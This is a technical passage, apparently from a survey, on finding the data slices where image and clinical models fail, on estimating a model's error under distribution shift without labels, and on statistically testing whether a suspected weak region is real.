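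Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) show in *SliceLine* that an exact search is still feasible. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies their algorithm to image models and explains its steps. SliceLine first measures the size and error of every slice defined by one condition, such as "gender = male". It ranks these slices by a score that balances error against size using a weight, α. It then combines conditions, for example "gender = male and at least 90% hidden", and updates the ranking after each round.

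SliceLine keeps the search manageable by safely discarding many combinations before it checks them. By default, the software requires at least ten examples per slice and allows at most four conditions. If only eight images show people at night, it can skip every narrower slice, such as men at night, because none can contain more than eight. With so many candidates, small slices can look bad by chance, as *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns about the earlier search method it presents.

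A search of this kind can find only slices defined by recorded attributes. It would have found the patients without chest drains only if the hospital's data had included a column for drains. *HiBug2* (2025) avoids this limit by using a vision-language model to tag the images, then searching combinations of tags, again with a minimum slice size and a maximum number of conditions. The quality of the slices is therefore limited by the quality of the tags.

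### Methods from 2024 to 2026

#### Compact regions

None of the methods above measures directly whether a slice is coherent. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, propose a measure that needs no labelled slices. They link each example to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space of a pretrained model. The compactness of a slice is the average number of links from one of its members to another. Their method gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

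Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset. With λ = 0 the result is simply the examples with the highest loss. As λ rises, the method gives up isolated errors in favour of examples that lie close together.

On 886 of the public test cases derived from Domino's evaluation, this method's precision at ten was 47% for correlation slices, compared with 36% for Domino. It was 61% for rare slices, compared with 53%, and 61% for slices with wrong labels, compared with 52%. Since the method uses only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification. For a model that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, it found a slice whose sampled images were all taken at night. The model's average precision, a standard measure for object detection, was 53.8%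 on that slice and 71.4% overall. The method doesn't name the slices it finds, so a person still had to notice that these images were taken at night.

#### Concepts inside the model

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that a slice description from a separate model such as CLIP may have little to do with the reason for the errors. They work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. An error must therefore come either from a wrongly predicted concept or from the way the last step combines the concepts.

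CB-SLICE first finds the concepts with the most influence on misclassified held-out examples. It sets each concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the class probabilities move. If the model thinks the concept is present with probability c, the concept's score is

(1 − c) × (movement when absent) + c × (movement when present).

It then clusters the misclassified examples by the model's predictions for the highest-scoring concepts. Extra terms in the clustering favour slices whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts. Finally, it describes each slice by the concepts that most affect which examples belong to it.

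On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a slice of landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds because it wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. Background alone could not explain these errors, as the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In other slices, the model predicted all the main concepts correctly but still got the class wrong, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. The remedy for those slices is to add more examples of the combination, whereas the remedy for a wrongly predicted concept is to add training images that help the model recognize that concept.

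#### Hypotheses in words

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to suggest what the errors have in common. It first translates the embeddings of images from one class into the space of an image-text model, then subtracts the average for the misclassified images from the average for the correctly classified ones. The difference should represent whatever the correct cases have and the errors lack. LADDER retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports, and the language model turns them into hypotheses about attributes. Images that match an attribute poorly form a candidate slice, which LADDER keeps if its error rate is at least 10% above that of the class.

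For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and LADDER correctly identified patients without chest tubes as the weak slice. The sentences came from reports on a different collection of X-rays, so the method does not need a report for each image. However, it needs reports that mention the relevant feature and an image-text model that can recognize it.

A list of attributes is less useful for object detection, where an error may depend on how objects are arranged. The problem may be a "bicycle partially hidden by a person", but the attributes "bicycle" and "person" also fit many photographs that cause no errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches over whole sentences. A language model proposes some from general knowledge and others from captions of the data. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 on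 how well it fits each sentence. GH-ESD keeps a sentence if errors become more common as the score rises. For example, it kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed no consistent trend.

GH-ESD computes the trend within a sliding window of scores and uses the steepest value it finds, so a single steep stretch is enough to pass the test. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a rank correlation, the results hardly changed.

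Zhang and colleagues evaluated GH-ESD on more than 12,000 images in which experts had defined 21 kinds of detection error. Its precision at ten was 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, and a language model judged 74% of them relevant to a known type of error. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, of which the language model judged 36% relevant. Real data would probably be harder, because the researchers had replaced the detectors' predictions with correct answers wherever an error did not belong to a known slice.

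### What each method needs

All of these methods require a trained model and labelled examples. Their other requirements often decide which of them a practitioner can use.

| Method | Additional requirement | Main settings to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The network's embeddings | Number of clusters (chosen automatically) | Unnamed clusters |
| Spotlight | Embeddings | Minimum size | Unnamed regions |
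| Domino | An image-text model and a list of phrases | γ and the number of slices | Clusters with a phrase |
| SliceLine | Recorded attributes for every example | α, minimum size, number of conditions | Combinations of attributes |
| Manifold compactness | Embeddings from a pretrained model | λ, slice size, number of neighbours | Unnamed slices |
| CB-SLICE | Concept labels and a concept bottleneck model | Number of slices and concepts | Clusters with a list of concepts |
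| LADDER | An image-text model, captions or reports, and a language model | Similarity threshold | Attributes in words |
| GH-ESD | A language model and a vision-language model | Thresholds for match and trend | Sentences |

### CB-SLICE against earlier methods

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with four of the other methods on datasets with known weak groups. Besides precision at ten, they report the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the known group. Suppose a discovered slice has 200 images, and 60 of them belong to the known group, including nine of the top ten. The slice scores 0.90 on precision at ten and 0.30 on the second measure.

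The table gives both scores, in that order, for a concept bottleneck model trained in two stages. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. The MNIST-Sum task is to add two handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
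| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

On Waterbirds, the ten most typical images in Domino's slice were mostly from the right group, but 83% of the whole slice was not. The second measure matters because someone who looked only at those ten images would identify the right group, but giving the whole slice more weight would mostly upweight images from other groups.

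CB-SLICE scored highest in seven of the eight comparisons, but it had two advantages. Its concept labels for Waterbirds include the background, and those for CelebA include hair colour and make-up, so they already name the attributes that define the weak groups. It also clusters only misclassified examples, among which the weak groups are much more common than in the full data. Konforti and colleagues think this explains much of the difference. Neither measure penalizes a slice for leaving out most of the group, so a method that returns many small, pure slices can score well on both.

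Scores from different papers are not comparable either. Zhang and colleagues report a precision at ten of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA. Some of the difference between these scores and those of Konforti and colleagues must come from the set-up. On CelebA, Konforti and colleagues predict a person's sex, while Zhang and colleagues predict hair colour. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues drew new validation images from the training set, where the weak groups are much rarer than in the official validation set.

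### Hidden groups in medical images

Hospitals usually check a model's performance by age, sex and other recorded characteristics. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tests what such a check can miss. It added two artificial marks to medical images and treated only one as known. Comparing images with and without the known mark revealed some loss of performance but missed the much larger gaps caused by the other mark. Slice discovery found those gaps without information about either mark. It also returned a subgroup that matched neither mark, perhaps reflecting a real feature of the images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that detects enlarged hearts. It reports the share of positive cases in each discovered group, which matters because some performance measures fall when positive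 cases are rare, even if the model is no worse at recognizing them.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, also study collapsed lungs. They trained models on chest X-rays in which tubes and other devices were artificially linked to healthy lungs, then ran Domino with different kinds of information. Without slice discovery, 47% of the misclassified images belonged to the group with devices. Domino's precision at ten was 57% with images alone and 64% when they added the technical data stored with each image. The words that best distinguished the slices from correctly classified images included "tube" and "line".

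The added data helped most when they directly recorded the cause of the errors. In another experiment, the weak group was X-rays taken from the side. Precision was 91% with the technical data alone, which include the view, and 62% with images alone. But when the weak group had many wrong labels, precision with the technical data alone was 36%, and more than half of those runs found no valid slice.

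Descriptions can also be indirect. In the experiment with wrong labels, the weak group was frontal X-rays, and the most distinctive word was "portable". A reader who knows that portable machines take frontal X-rays can make sense of this, but others might conclude that the machine was at fault. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that discovered groups can be hard for clinicians to interpret and may have little connection to retraining. It proposes inferring groups along dimensions that people can understand and check.

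### Whether a coherent slice is a real one

Most evaluations of slice discovery assume that if people can easily describe a slice, the model must do badly on everything that fits the description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 15 computer science students. The model's task was to detect objects in everyday photographs, and the study used five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

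Each participant saw 12 slices of 20 photographs. Some slices came from Domino and some from PlaneSpot, another method that clusters images by appearance and error. The rest were random samples of the model's errors, which served as a baseline. For each slice, the participant described a group on which the model seemed to do badly and marked the photographs that fitted. Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that matched the description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

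They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino evidently helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were wrong. PlaneSpot's slices were just as coherent, and participants found both methods' slices much easier to describe than random errors, but fewer than half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's slices were correct.

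Among slices from the two algorithms, coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, almost the same as the 61% across all slices from these algorithms. Participants also disagreed with each other. Three people described each slice, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the slices and three different ones for 30%.

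Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause the problem by selecting errors. Suppose a model finds the train in 80% of all photographs of trains, and also in 80% of those with snow. Among 200 snowy photographs, it misses the train in 40. An algorithm that looks for similar images with high error could return 20 of those 40, and anyone who saw them would conclude that the model fails in snow. Collecting more snowy photographs would then waste money.

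The study is small, and its participants knew about machine learning but had no expertise in the images. A radiologist might do better with X-rays. Still, a description that fits every image in a slice is a hypothesis until someone has tested it on images that the algorithm did not select. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also show users evidence against their hypothesis. In this example, that evidence would be the 160 snowy photographs in which the model found the train.

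## Locating hard regions in a new population that has no labels

Slice discovery needs labelled examples, because it looks for groups of examples that the model often gets wrong. A hospital about to adopt a model may have thousands of patient records but no outcomes for them yet. Its staff can see what the model predicts for each patient and how confident it is, but not which predictions are right. Methods for this situation estimate the error, and each relies on an assumption about how the new population differs from the old one.

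### Why the inputs cannot settle the error

Suppose a model predicts whether patients will be readmitted. Region B contains patients over 80 who live alone, and region A contains everyone else. On held-out source data, the model's error is 5% in A and 20% in B. It predicts readmission for every patient in B, and 80% of them are readmitted. In the target hospital, half the patients are in each region.

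If the relation between records and readmission is the same in both hospitals, the target error is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%.

But the target hospital may run a home-care programme that isn't in the records, so that only 40% of the patients in B return. The error in B is then 60%, and the overall error is 32.5%.

The source data, target records, predictions and confidence scores are identical in the two cases. A method that uses nothing else must give the same estimate in both, so it will be wrong by 10 percentage points or more in at least one of them. These data also don't determine which region is harder. If 98% of the patients in B return, the error there is only 2%, and A is the harder region.

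*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy unless the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions together leave only one possible relation between input and label in the target. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible classifier for the target, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

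### Reweighting source errors

Covariate shift is the assumption that the relation between input and label stays the same, which rules out the home-care programme. Source errors then remain informative, but some source examples represent many target patients and others represent few. The estimated target error in a region is

Σ w(xᵢ)eᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ),

where the sums run over the held-out source examples in the region, and eᵢ is 1 if the model gets example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, which is how common an input like x is in the target divided by how common it is in the source.

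Estimating each density separately is difficult for inputs with many features. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a way round this, which is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives x a probability p of coming from the target, then

w(x) = p/(1 − p) × (number of source inputs / number of target inputs).

With equal numbers of each, an input with p = 0.75 gets a weight of 3, and one with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

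Take a region with 200 held-out source examples. The model makes 18 errors on 180 of them, which have a weight of 0.5, and 8 errors on the other 20, which have a weight of 8. The unweighted error is 26/200, or 13%. The weighted error is

(18 × 0.5 + 8 × 8) / (180 × 0.5 + 20 × 8) = 73/250 = 29.2%.

This estimate depends mostly on 20 examples. A common measure of the lost information is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 250²/1,325, or about 47. The 200 weighted examples therefore give about as precise an estimate as 47 unweighted ones, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* tested this rule of thumb on prediction intervals. Weighted intervals were less reliable than ordinary ones, but they varied by almost the same amount as ordinary intervals built from a sample of the effective size. *Conformal Predictive Systems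 Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also warns that weighting somewhat reduces reliability.

A practitioner who already suspects which groups have changed can use one weight for each group. If patients who live alone make up 5% of the source and 30% of the target, each gets a weight of 6. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this avoids estimating a density ratio over every feature. It also requires assuming that the mix of patients within each group stays the same.

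#### Where the source has no data

Reweighting cannot estimate the error on a kind of input that never occurs in the source. Suppose 30% of target patients come from a ward that the source hospital lacks, and the reweighted error on the other 70% is 10%. The overall error could be anything from 7%, if the model is always right on the new ward, to 37%, if it is always wrong. The formula still gives 10%, with no sign that the new ward is missing from the estimate. The classifier that separates source from target can identify those patients, since its p will be close to 1 for them.

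Models often do worse where source data is thin, but how much worse varies. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, tested five kinds of classifier on synthetic data with known densities. They split the inputs into a region where the source is denser and one where the target is denser. With a simple rule linking four features to the label, a random forest was 97.6% accurate in the first region and 92.1% in the second. With a more complicated rule and the same shift, its accuracy was 91.9% in the first and 60.4% in the second. Logistic regression, which suits the simple rule, did about equally well in both regions (96.5% and 96.8%).

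*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. It uses a generative model to score how closely each patient at an external hospital resembles the patients in the development data, then compares the prediction model's performance on similar and dissimilar patients. In every case, the model did markedly worse on the dissimilar patients, and the usual average for the whole hospital had hidden this gap. Labels are needed to measure the gap but not to group the patients.

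### Estimates from the model's confidence

A model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so a fall in confidence may indicate a rise in error. The simplest method estimates the model's accuracy as the average probability the model gives to its predictions. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only a ranking of examples by confidence:

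1. Choose a confidence score s(x), such as the highest class probability.
2. On held-out source data, find the threshold t for which the share of examples with s(x) < t equals the model's error rate.
3. Estimate the target error as the share of target examples with s(x) < t.

If a model gets 100 of 1,000 source examples wrong, the threshold is set so that 100 source examples have a confidence below it, for example at 0.72. If 230 of 1,000 target examples fall below 0.72, the estimated target error is 23%. The share of target examples below the threshold within a single region estimates the error in that region.

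The next table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on source data. Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. The reweighting method here compares how common each level of confidence is in source and target. The disagreement method trains two networks on the same data and estimates the error as the share of target examples on which their predictions differ.

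| Target data | Reweighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, collected differently | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| BREEDS living things, familiar subpopulations | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| BREEDS living things, new subpopulations | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS objects, new subpopulations | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

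ATC did best in every row, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points on new subpopulations, where practitioners most need them.

#### Confident mistakes

ATC allows for errors made with high confidence. On the source data, the number of examples below its threshold equals the number of errors, so there are as many errors above the threshold as correct predictions below it. The estimate for a target region is right only if these two counts are also equal there.

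Suppose 30 of 200 patients in a region fall below the threshold, giving an estimated error of 15%. If 10 of those 30 predictions are correct and 60 of the other 170 are wrong, the true error is 80/200, or 40%. A shortcut can easily cause this underestimate. A network that relies on the background may label a waterbird on land as a landbird just as confidently as it labels a real landbird.

ATC can still be accurate when a classifier uses a shortcut. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier with one reliable feature and one spurious one, ATC stays accurate when only the strength of the spurious correlation changes. But if the reliable feature loses its most extreme values in the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy. The reliable feature then outweighs the shortcut in fewer cases, which leaves fewer low-confidence correct predictions to offset the high-confidence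 errors.

#### Calibration by class

An accuracy estimate can also be right overall but wrong for a class. Suppose a model makes 900 predictions of a common condition, with 92% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and 100 predictions of a rare one, with 62% average confidence and 80% accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy are both 89% overall, but confidence understates accuracy by 18 points for the rare condition, so a practitioner relying on it would send the wrong cases for inspection.

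*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with MOVAL, a tool that adjusts the model's confidence separately for each class until the estimated performance on that class matches the true performance on labelled source data, then combines several confidence scores. It can estimate sensitivity and precision as well as accuracy. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of the best earlier methods for real-world classification, and more than 50% lower for segmentation (outlining a brain lesion, for example).

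Li and colleagues focus on changes in how images are acquired, such as different scanner settings. MOVAL's adjustments come from source data, so they can fail if the link between confidence and correctness differs in the target data. A class can also contain hidden groups, so an estimate for all collapsed lungs would still combine patients with and without chest drains.

### Estimates from disagreement between models

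If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Agreement is less informative because both may be wrong. Suppose that in some region both models are wrong on 35% of examples and each is wrong alone on another 5%. Each has a 40% error rate, but they disagree on only 10% of examples. Two networks trained on the same data are likely to learn the same shortcut, so disagreement can be low in the region where the shortcut fails.

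Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use disagreement in a way that includes a partial check. On many datasets, the target accuracy of different models is a nearly linear function of their source accuracy, once both are on a suitable scale:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Finding a and b this way takes target labels. Baek and colleagues discovered that for neural networks, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows almost the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels.

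For satellite images, the agreement line has a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. For a model with 60% source accuracy, this line gives an estimated target accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 53.1% from the line fitted with true labels. The average error of such estimates was 2 points or less on datasets where the linear pattern held.

The pattern doesn't always hold. On images of cancer tissue from a new hospital, the source accuracy of different models explained only 26% of the variation in their target accuracy. Source agreement explained only 23% of the variation in target agreement, so a practitioner could have seen without labels that the method was unreliable there. The check requires a collection of networks, and Baek and colleagues used at least 150 for most datasets. They found the link between agreement and accuracy by experiment, so a linear trend in agreement is good evidence that an accuracy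 estimate is reliable, but doesn't guarantee it.

A more cautious approach searches for a second model that agrees with the original on source data but disagrees with it as often as possible on the target. The more the two disagree on the target, the lower the method's lower bound on the original model's accuracy there. The bound holds provided that the original disagrees with the true target labels no more often than it does with the second model. *ODD* (2025) makes the bound less pessimistic by accounting for how much the source and target overlap. In its experiments on synthetic data, the bound came closer to the true accuracy as the overlap grew.

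### When inputs and label proportions shift together

An alternative to assuming covariate shift is to assume label shift, where the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This happens, for example, when a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms do not change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues show that the same data can support different error estimates under the two assumptions.

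Suppose 500 of 1,000 source patients are ill. A test is positive for 450 of them and for 100 of the 500 healthy patients. The model predicts illness whenever the test is positive. In the target population, 270 of 1,000 patients test positive. Under covariate shift, a positive test is as reliable as before. Under label shift, 270 positive tests are possible only if 100 patients are ill, since 90% of 100 plus 20% of 900 is 270.

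| Assumption | Errors among the 270 positives | Errors among the 730 negatives | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 49 (18%) | 81 (11%) | 13% |
| Label shift | 180 (67%) | 10 (1%) | 19% |

The overall estimates differ by six points, but those for the positive patients differ by almost 50.

In practice, both the inputs and the label proportions may change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow for this with an assumption called sparse joint shift. The label and a few features may change together in any way, but the other features must keep the same distribution among people who share the same label and values of those few features. Their example is a company whose customers leave more often in some states and less often in others. Customers who leave from a given state must still resemble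 those who left from it before.

Features whose relationship to the label stays stable can be enough to recover the missing labels statistically. If customers who leave complain more than those who stay, a rise in complaints within one state indicates that more customers there are leaving. The stable features must differ enough between the labels, and the method can't work if the relationship changes for too many features.

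Their algorithm, SEES, searches for weights w(x, y) that depend on the label and at most a few features, and that make the reweighted source inputs match the target inputs. It then estimates the change in average loss as

(1/n) Σ [w(xᵢ, yᵢ) − 1] × lossᵢ,

summed over the n labelled source examples. The features on which the weights depend also show which groups have changed.

In one experiment, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested SEES on a model that predicts COVID-19 test results. In the source data, 40% of people in each age group tested positive. In the target, they raised this rate to 80% for older people and 50% for younger ones. The correct weights for older people are therefore 2 for a positive case (80/40) and one third for a negative case (20/60). SEES identified age as the feature that had shifted and estimated that accuracy would drop by 16.7 points, close to the true drop of 15.5. A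 method that assumes label shift estimated a drop of 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated only 1.6.

That test satisfied the assumption by construction. The next table covers real differences between states or years, where nobody knows whether the assumption holds. The figures are root-mean-square errors of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Label shift | Covariate shift |
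|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a 66% reduction in error, compares SEES with the worse of two alternatives on the insurance data. The reduction is 19% compared with the better alternative, and the discrete version of SEES does slightly worse than that alternative. SEES's error also tends to grow as more features shift.

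*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) presents a later model of this kind that also estimates AUC in the target. The model outperformed leading reweighting methods in simulations with spurious correlations, but it depends on choosing the right form for the shift and on enough overlap between source and target.

### Error by group in recent work

If the target data include group membership, a practitioner can make a separate estimate for each group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes that label shift holds within each group, so a disease may become rarer among women and more common among men. It estimates each group's new label proportions from unlabelled data, much as in the example with 270 positive tests, and uses them to correct the model's probabilities. It also derives a way to estimate the model's risk without target labels.

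Another approach tests only whether accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a small logistic regression on labelled source data to predict whether the main model is right. The regression's inputs are 12 signals computed from the main model's outputs, such as its highest class probability. The method applies the regression to source test data and to the target data, then runs a statistical test on the difference in average predicted correctness. It returns "suitable" only if the test rules out a drop larger than a chosen margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

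They tested this on satellite images divided into subsets by characteristics such as time and place. With a margin of zero, the filter never returned "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the target. It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller. The nearly 29,000 experiments in total reused 46 subsets and three trained models, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

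Pouget and colleagues restrict the method to covariate shift and warn that it tests average accuracy, so a subset can pass even if the model fails on a group within it. They recommend periodically labelling a small target sample to correct the margin. If the filter overestimates accuracy by 4 points on the target and by 1 point on the source test data, it underestimates the drop in accuracy by 3 points, so a 3-point margin should shrink to zero.

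Combining a few labels with unlabelled data can also make estimates of a model's performance on each group much more precise. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates the probability of each label from the labelled patients and the scores that several models give to unlabelled ones. It then uses these probabilities to fill in the missing labels within a group. On hospital records, this reduced the error of performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labelled patients alone.

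### Choosing between classifiers on the target

Confidence can also help decide which of several models to use in each region. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a repaired model is often worse on the majority. On Waterbirds, the paper's JTT model was about 11 points more accurate than ERM on each minority group and about 4 points less accurate on each majority group.

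CosMoS first calibrates the models on source data to a similar degree, so that none is chosen just because it is overconfident. It then divides the unlabelled target inputs into clusters of about 50 and uses the model with the highest average confidence in each cluster. It averages because confidence on a single input is noisy.

Chen, Lee and colleagues tested CosMoS on many mixtures of the groups. On Waterbirds, CosMoS had an average accuracy of 91.7% with clusters and 90.4% without them, compared with 90.7% for JTT and 87.2% for ERM. CosMoS was on average 0.7 points less accurate than the best single model for each group, while JTT was 2.5 points less accurate. On MultiNLI, clustering did not help because the clusters failed to separate the groups, and averaging the models' outputs did as well as CosMoS without clusters.

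CosMoS can also help locate the hard regions. If JTT is more confident than ERM in a cluster, the shortcut may be failing there. But if every model is confidently wrong in a cluster, CosMoS will still choose one of them. Chen, Lee and colleagues advise against using CosMoS when the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or gender.

### Deciding what to inspect

A practitioner can use these estimates to decide which regions to label first. Regions with almost no source data come first, because their error is unknown. The practitioner can reasonably rank the rest by multiplying each region's share of the target population by its estimated error. If the aim is to protect the worst group, a small region with a high error may still come first. Regions where the methods give very different estimates are also worth labeling, since at least one method's assumptions must be wrong there. Some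 labels should go to randomly chosen patients, because a confident mistake shared by all the models will not show up in any ranking.

Unlabelled data can rank regions for inspection in this way, but it can't confirm a conditional shift. SEES may infer one, but only under the assumption that other relations have stayed the same. Confirming a shift, or working out how much of a loss each type of shift has caused, requires labels, or at least weak ones, though not necessarily many. In the readmission example, checking the model's predictions against 30 outcomes from region B would reveal about 6 errors if nothing had changed and about 18 if the hospital had a home-care programme.

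## Testing whether a hard region is real

Thirty outcomes can show whether region B is really hard because the practitioner chose that region in advance. Practitioners find most hard regions by searching through many candidates, and the worst of many candidates tends to look bad even if the model is equally good on all of them.

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% in each of 100 groups, and a practitioner tests it on 50 people from each. The expected number of errors is 10 per group. Any one group has a 1.4% chance of 17 or more errors, but there is a 77% chance that at least one of the 100 groups has that many. On average, the worst group's measured error rate is 35% and the best group's is 7%, although both have a true rate of 20%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

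Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, use the same group sizes and accuracy in one of their simulations. They show that the usual summaries of how performance differs between groups, such as the gap between the best and the worst, are too high on average. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

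In the example, the true error rates have zero variance between groups, but the sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured error rates vary with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. A practitioner can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the observed variance.

Margins of error are often computed by resampling the data many times (the bootstrap), but they can be wrong because resampling adds noise of its own. In 1,000 runs of the simulation by Lum and colleagues, uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance. After correction for both the noise in the original sample and the noise added by resampling, the intervals contained it in 99.7% of runs.

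### Separating the search from the test

If the practitioner draws another 50 people from the group that looked worst, and the group is really no harder than the rest, the expected number of errors is again 10 and the chance of reaching 17 is 1.4%. Seventeen errors would now be strong evidence that the group is harder, because only one group is being tested. The original 50 people can't provide this evidence, since the practitioner picked the group because of their errors.

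The simplest safeguard is to split the labelled data, search for weak groups in one part and test them in the other. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend this when the number of possible groups is unlimited. For example, a practitioner can fit a decision tree on one part and test each of its leaves as a candidate group on the other.

SHIFT, the method of Singh and colleagues, applies the same idea to a drop in performance between source and target. An expert first sets a minimum subgroup size and the largest acceptable drop. SHIFT then uses half the data to identify one subgroup of people likely to have a larger drop, and tests that subgroup on the other half. In a simulation with 8,000 points from each population, it detected a conditional shift in a small subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether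 distributions differ.

Singh and colleagues also studied a readmission model whose accuracy fell by 6.1% when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. SHIFT found a subgroup containing 41.8% of the target patients in which accuracy fell by 15.4%. The variable that best explained the drop was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. The confirmed subgroup had led them to a data error that reweighting would not have fixed.

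### Testing several regions at once

A search may produce several candidates, which brings back the multiple-comparison problem on a smaller scale. The usual remedy starts with a p-value for each region, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing is wrong there. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged regions that are false alarms. With N regions and a limit α, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

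p₍ₗ₎ ≤ α × l/N,

where l is its place in the order, and flags that region and all those before it.

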